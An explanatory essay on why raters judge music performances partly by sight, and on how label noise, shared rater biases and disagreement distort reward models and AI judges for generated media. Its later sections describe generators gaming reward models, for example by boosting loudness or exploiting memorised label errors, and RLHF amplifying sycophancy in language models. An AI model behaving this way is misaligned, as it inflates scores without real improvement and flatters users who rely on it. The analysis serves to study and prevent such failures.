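In experiments published in 2013, Tsay gave people six-second clips of the three finalists in each of ten classical music competitions and asked which finalist the judges had chosen. People did better with silent video than with clips that had sound, although most had expected sound to be the best guide.

Mehr and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine of the ten sets of clips, then tried new ones. One weakness of the original experiment was that finalists often played different pieces and were filmed from different angles. Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez (2026) removed this weakness in *When eyes outvote ears* by choosing four violin competitions in which three semi-finalists had played the same passage and the camera work was similar. They also matched the loudness of the recordings. The table shows how often people identified the winner.

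| Experiment | Guessing | Silent video | Sound only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay, people with little musical experience | 33% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 35.4% |
| Tsay, professional musicians | 33% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 29.5% |
| Mehr and colleagues, Tsay's clips | 33% | 38.7% | 29.7% | 36.4% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner and runner-up | 50% | 51.1% | 44.6% | 42.6% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner and weaker competitor | 50% | 45.2% | 68.4% | 63.6% |
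| Vogt and colleagues, same passage | 33% | 50.5% | 35.1% | 38.0% |

The effect replicates when the performers are close in quality, but disappears or reverses when they are not. In the fourth row, people did no better than guessing with silent video, and Mehr and colleagues called this a failure to replicate. Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *Sight vs. Sound Judgments of Music Performance Depend on Relative Performer Quality* and found that people had still done significantly better with silent video than with sound.

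Chiba and colleagues then tested 155 people in Japan on competitions for the piano and the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese stringed instrument. For both instruments, sound became more useful relative to sight when the gap in quality was larger. But in close contests, silent video was significantly better than sound only for the piano, and in unequal contests, sound was significantly better only for the shamisen.

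Results for groups of musicians are less consistent. Tsay found the effect for ensembles, but *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips* (Wilbiks and Yi, 2022) used the same silent clips and found that participants answered correctly only 35.0% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Samma, Honda and Fujii (2025) used recordings of Japanese brass band competitions to test whether musical experience changes the effect. Musicians who didn't play in brass bands did best with silent video, while brass band players did no better with silent video than with sound.

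Expertise in the particular instrument may therefore help people judge a performance by its sound. Professional violinists and violists also did better than other participants in Vogt and colleagues' sound-only test, but there were only six of them. General musical ability seems to matter less, since scores on a test of musical hearing did not predict success in Mehr and colleagues' experiments.

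In every experiment, the right answer was the verdict of a jury that had watched the musicians, so the results don't show that people hear quality badly. Tsay told WGBH (2013), a US public broadcaster, that the juries had probably given too much weight to what they saw. If so, people who watched silent video would match the verdict because the same movements influenced them. Alternatively, movement may reveal skill that a few seconds of sound do not. A jury that heard the whole performances without seeing them would help to decide between these explanations.

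The small number of competitions also limits the conclusions. Vogt and colleagues had 104 participants but only four competitions, so one winner with unusually expressive movements could noticeably raise the silent-video result.

### Judging the sound of a generated video

Studies of how pictures change ratings of sound are more useful evidence for generated video. Vogt and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 1,298 participants, in which people rated musical performances about half a standard deviation higher when they could see as well as hear them. Samma and colleagues cite an experiment by Behne and Wöllner in which changing the video changed people's ratings of a performance even though the sound was identical.

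Raters who watch two generated clips and say which sounds better may therefore choose the one that looks better. The competition experiments suggest that this risk is greatest when the soundtracks are close in quality. If most raters prefer the same clip's visuals, they will share the bias, and adding more raters won't correct it.

What people see may influence their judgment of sound less in generated video than in concerts. A violinist's movements produce the music and show how the violinist means it to sound, whereas a picture of waves shows little about how well a generator has made the sound of the sea. Researchers could measure the effect by pairing the same soundtrack with two different videos and asking raters which sounds better. Raters who hear no difference should call it a tie or split evenly, so any consistent preference must come from the pictures.

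Until someone has done this, the safest way to compare sound quality is to play the soundtracks without the pictures, at matched loudness. Raters then need to watch the clips with sound to judge whether sound and picture fit together, since footsteps can sound natural on their own and still come half a second late. Developers who want to know which video people would rather watch should ask that separately. In that case, the picture's influence on the answer is not an error.

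## What unreliable labels do to a reward model

A reward model can learn to rank outputs correctly from labels with many random errors if it has enough labels. A bias that all raters share does more harm, because the reward model learns the bias as part of quality and a generator trained on its scores then exaggerates it. When raters have different tastes, the reward model learns an average or majority view that can suit a minority badly.

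### Random errors shrink the gaps

Suppose raters record the wrong winner in a share e of comparisons, whichever outputs they see. Output A should win with probability p. It wins in the labels if it deserved to and the rater made no mistake, which has probability (1 − e)p, or if it deserved to lose and the rater made one, which has probability e(1 − p). Together these give:

recorded chance that A wins = e + (1 − 2e)p

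The table uses e = 0.18, the error rate at which two raters agree about 70% of the time. The gaps are differences between Bradley–Terry scores.

| True chance that A wins | Recorded chance | True gap | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 75% | 66% | 1.10 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 76% | 2.20 | 1.13 |
| 99% | 81% | 4.60 | 1.47 |

The better output still wins in more than half of the labels, so the reward model still ranks the outputs in the right order. But the gaps between their rewards shrink, and the largest gaps shrink most. An output that should always win does so in only 82% of the labels, which limits the learned gap to about 1.5.

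Smaller gaps take more labels to detect. For two nearly equal outputs, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e)², which is about 2.4 for e = 0.18 and 25 for e = 0.4.

Experiments show how much label noise text reward models can tolerate. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained on clean labels averaged 84.3% on RewardBench, a standard test. The average fell to 75.7% when half the training labels were arbitrary and to 53.2%, close to guessing, when all of them were. If an arbitrary label is right half the time, about a quarter of the labels were wrong in the half-arbitrary case, so e was about 0.25.

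The formula describes what a model learns from unlimited data. With a limited dataset, a large model can also memorise individual wrong labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that a generator can then exploit the memorised errors to raise its score without improving.

### Correcting for a known error rate

Developers who know e can reverse the formula:

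p = (recorded chance − e) / (1 − 2e)

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) applies this idea to direct preference optimisation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected training loss:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss with the recorded label − e × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2e)

At e = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because the labels are pure noise. According to the guide, most real error rates are between 0.05 and 0.2.

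The correction is sensitive to e, which developers usually have to estimate. If an output wins 75.6% of the time in the labels, its corrected chance of winning is 82% if e = 0.10, 90% if e = 0.18 and 99% if e = 0.24.

Correcting for label errors can erase real differences of taste. If 82% of people sincerely prefer A and 18% prefer B, a developer who treats the 18% as mistakes will wrongly raise the predicted probability that a person prefers A from 82% to 100%.

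Error rates also differ between kinds of flaw. Suppose a missing arm and a sixth finger each make an image lose 90% of comparisons when raters look carefully. Raters misjudge 5% of the pairs with the missing arm, but 40% of those with the sixth finger, because many don't notice it. The reward model then subtracts about 1.8 points for the missing arm and only 0.3 for the extra finger. It penalizes the more noticeable flaw about six times as much, even though all the raters' mistakes are random.

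### One score for people who disagree

Suppose 60% of people prefer a painterly picture of a castle and 40% prefer a photographic one. The Bradley–Terry model scores the painterly picture about 0.4 higher, and a system that always returns the higher-scoring picture will give everyone the painterly one.

Averaging ratings can reverse the result of a vote. If the 60% rate the painterly picture 4 and the photographic one 3, while the 40% rate them 1 and 4, the painterly picture averages 2.8 and the photographic one 3.4. The painterly picture wins the vote, but the photographic one has the higher average because the minority feels more strongly. A reward model trained on choices can't account for how strongly raters feel, because each choice counts the same.

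An average also hides disagreement. A clip that four people all rate 3 has the same average as one they rate 1, 1, 5 and 5. The obvious remedy is to train a reward model to predict the whole distribution of ratings.

In *Aligning Human Sense*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) presented a video reward model that predicts a distribution of scores. They used Video-Bench, in which four people rated each clip on nine qualities. They first separated out the clips on which raters agreed, meaning that at least three gave the same score and the fourth differed by at most one point. Raters disagreed by this standard on 29% of clips when judging whether the clip showed the right action, and on 43% when judging motion.

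The researchers trained a scoring model on the clips that passed and used it to rescore the rest, whereas the filter in *HPSv3* discards contested pairs. They then trained the reward model on the original and rescored labels together. Its training loss included the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

This method doesn't teach the model how much people disagree, because its target for each clip is a single point. In the simplest version, the distance between a predicted distribution and that point is the average distance of the predicted scores from it. If the target is 3, a prediction split evenly between 1 and 5 has a distance of 2, while one that puts all its probability on 3 has a distance of 0. The loss therefore penalises any spread. A clip rated 1, 1, 5 and 5 gets one new score from the scoring model, which learned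 only from clips that raters agreed on.

Training on the rescored labels improved accuracy slightly. Excluding ties, the reward model chose the right clip in 83.3% of test pairs on action, compared with 80.3% after training on the raw ratings. On motion, accuracy rose from 86.4% to 87.9%. The test had only about 100 pairs, and these percentages are consistent with 66 of them having a clear winner, so the gains would be two pairs on action and one on motion. With ties included, the gain on motion was larger, from 65.7% to 71.7%.

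Zhai and colleagues also trained a video generator on each reward model. The rescored labels raised the average of seven automatic scores by about one point with each of two training methods. They noticed that some clips with high average ratings were poor, so part of the disagreement they removed was probably error, but the scoring model cannot distinguish a careless rating from an unusual taste.

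*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also predicts a distribution of scores, for images, which they say represents the model's uncertainty rather than the spread of opinion. Most of their training images had only one final score, because repeated ratings are expensive. The distribution still lets the model score images more finely. If it gives a 70% chance to a score of 4 and 30% to 3.5, the reward is 3.85, so two images that would both round to 4 can get different rewards.

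Their larger model matched human preferences 89.6% of the time on their own test set, and a smaller one trained to imitate it matched them 88.6% of the time. These results don't show whether the models can predict when people will disagree. The researchers had several people rate each test image, then dropped the highest and lowest scores. This removes some mistakes, but it also removes the opinions of people whose taste differs from the rest. The reward is an average, so an image that divides people can score the same as one that everyone finds mediocre.

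The evidence is better for text. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compared predicted distributions with repeated human ratings and found that the predictions more often had several peaks on items where people disagreed more. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 25 human ratings per example, ordinary reward models' scores correlated much less with the average rating when raters disagreed strongly.

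With a perfect prediction of the spread of ratings, a developer must still decide what to maximise, such as the average rating, the share of people who give at least a 4, or the rating of the least satisfied tenth. The spread also doesn't show which people like which picture, so giving each user a castle they like requires a record of individual raters' choices.

### What a shared cue is worth

In the loudness test, listeners preferred the louder of two otherwise identical clips 61.2% of the time, counting ties as half a win. A reward model that learns this preference gives the louder clip a lead of:

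ln(0.612 / 0.388) ≈ 0.46

A generator can gain these 0.46 points on every clip by turning up the volume, which is enough to hide a real difference in quality. A voice that should lose 60% of comparisons is about 0.41 points behind, so if it is louder, it scores slightly higher than the better voice.

More random error in the labels would shrink the reward for better speech as well as the reward for loudness, so it would not solve this problem.

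To see why training enlarges the bias, consider how it changes a generator's output. Developers usually train a generator to raise the reward while staying close to its original version. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known ideal solution to this problem:

new probability of an output ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

β (beta) is the strength of the training. If two clips differ only in loudness, training multiplies the odds of the louder one by e^(0.46β). The table shows the effect on a generator that can make each clip at a normal or a louder volume.

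| Strength of training (β) | Louder clips, if half were loud before | Louder clips, if a tenth were loud before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 61% | 15% |
| 5 | 91% | 52% |
| 10 | 99% | 91% |

At β = 1, a generator that started with equal numbers of both reproduces the listeners' mild preference. With stronger training, nearly all of its output is the kind they mildly prefer, although no listener's opinion has changed. Training amplifies differences of taste in the same way. If the two castle styles were equally common at first, a 60–40 preference for the painterly style makes 98% of the pictures painterly at β = 10.

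The same formula also makes real improvements more common, but these may be rare in the generator's original output, while a cue such as loudness is easy to produce. Suppose 1% of the original clips are better by a full point, and half are loud. At β = 2, training raises the share of better clips to only 7% but the share of loud clips to 71%. At β = 5, the shares are 60% and 91%. Early gains in the reward can therefore come mostly from loudness.

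A developer can also leave the generator unchanged, produce several candidates and keep the one with the highest reward. If a tenth of the clips are loud, all are otherwise equally good, and the reward model scores loud clips higher, the top-scoring clip of 16 will be loud 81% of the time. A lead of 0.01 for loud clips would produce the same result as one of 0.46, because only the order of the scores matters. When candidates also differ in quality, a small bias decides only the close cases.

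These calculations assume that training only changes how often the generator makes each kind of clip. But training can also push a feature beyond anything the raters saw, as happened with vivid colour and loss of motion in images and video.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, so the bias in the reward predicted the direction of the change. Developers could run the same check for loudness or colour before training.

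They also derive the smallest penalty that prevents the increase. In the loudness example, it equals the value of the cue, 0.46 points for each louder clip. They have not tested the penalty in training, and it works only if the developer knows about the cue and can detect it reliably. It is easier to match the clips' loudness before scoring them.

A bias can also grow earlier, while the reward model is learning from the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites research in which image classifiers exaggerated the links between gender and activities in their training data. It argues that working conditions can shift raters' judgments in a consistent direction, and that the reward model may then learn that shift.

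### How high a perfect judge can score

Developers usually test a reward model or an AI judge by checking how often it matches raters' labels. If two raters agree 70% of the time because each is right 82% of the time, a perfect judge will match a single rater's label in only 82% of cases, because the label is wrong in the other 18%.

The limit is also 82% if raters make no mistakes but 18% of people disagree with the majority on each pair, because a judge can do no better than predict the majority's choice.

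For a given rate of agreement between raters, the highest accuracy a judge can reach against single labels is lower when some pairs are clear and others split raters almost evenly than when all pairs are equally hard. Suppose everyone agrees on 40% of pairs and people split evenly on the other 60%. Two raters agree 70% of the time, and no judge can match single labels more often than that. With two possible answers, 70% agreement is consistent with any limit between 70% and 82%. A judge that scores 70% may therefore be at the limit or up to 12 points below it, and finding out which requires several votes per pair.

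Kim, Jang and Yoo (2026), in *AVENUE*, collected enough votes to estimate the limit on how often a judge can match a single rater. Thirteen people ranked the outputs of several systems that edit video and sound, which gave 260 pairs from 60 edits. Two people agreed 71.1% of the time, and one person matched the majority of the other twelve 79.2% of the time. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would therefore match a single rater about 79% of the time.

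Kim and colleagues' main AI judge, Qwen3-Omni, matched single raters 67.0% of the time. They describe this as close to the human figure of 71.1%, but it is about 12 points below the best a judge could achieve. Qwen3-Omni matched the majority 72.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a person. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched single raters slightly less often (66.2%) but the majority slightly more often (73.6%). These figures may overstate how well the AI judges agree with people, because the researchers left out pairs on which a judge could not decide or changed its answer when the order of the clips was swapped.

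### AI judges compared with individual raters

In two other comparisons from 2026, AI judges were also close to individual people. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had a language model and 11 people decide whether voice assistants' answers met specific requirements. *PlaySuite* (2026) had an AI model and six people rate the progress in 60 gameplay videos on a five-level scale.

| Study | What counts as agreement | Judge and a person | Two people |
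|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Same preferred output | 67.0% | 71.1% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Same pass-or-fail answer | 82.6% | 79.3% |
| *PlaySuite* | Within one level | 90.4% | 93.0% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that their judge is statistically indistinguishable from an additional annotator. But the human annotators saw the judge's written evidence before they answered, which may have influenced their answers. The judge also read a transcript instead of listening to the audio, and checked requirements rather than stating a preference. So the result is weak evidence about which of two voices an AI model should prefer.

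In *PlaySuite*, alpha was 0.624 among the six people and 0.605 with the AI judge as a seventh rater. The drop looks small partly because only 6 of the 21 pairs of raters include the judge. Treating alpha as an average over pairs gives an agreement of about 0.56 between the judge and a person.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DRAMA-Eval*, compared an AI judge with people on acted dialogue. The judge scored 65% to 73% against individual raters, depending on the question, and 66% to 82% against the raters' most common answer. It earned half a point whenever only one side called a tie, so a judge that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%. The researchers report no comparable score for one person against another, so it is unclear whether the judge did as well as a human rater would.

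Two AI judges can agree with each other more than people do. On emotion in generated video, *EmoTrace-Bench* (2026) reports kappas of 0.62 to 0.68 between two AI models and 0.50 to 0.58 between two people. These kappas don't show whether the AI models applied the instructions more consistently or share the same mistakes.

A biased judge can score higher than a correct one. In the earlier example, where brightness misleads most raters in 30% of pairs, a judge that always picks the better clip matches 60% of single labels, while one misled by brightness in the same pairs matches 84%. A developer who selects judges by how often they match raters' labels would choose the biased one.

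An AI annotator can also match people's error rate while making different kinds of errors. In *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback* (2024), Wu, Huang and colleagues called GPT-4V, then a leading AI model, a reliable annotator because its 69.65% accuracy was close to the roughly 70% agreement reported between people. They used it to produce 135,000 preference labels. When many people label a dataset, their individual biases partly cancel, but a single AI model can repeat the same bias throughout, and asking it again won't necessarily remove that bias.

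The GPT-4V labels were still useful. A reward model trained on them matched human choices 66.4% of the time on average across three datasets, compared with 65.8% for one trained on human labels. But this test can't reveal a bias that GPT-4V shares with human raters, because learning that bias raises a reward model's agreement with the raters' choices.
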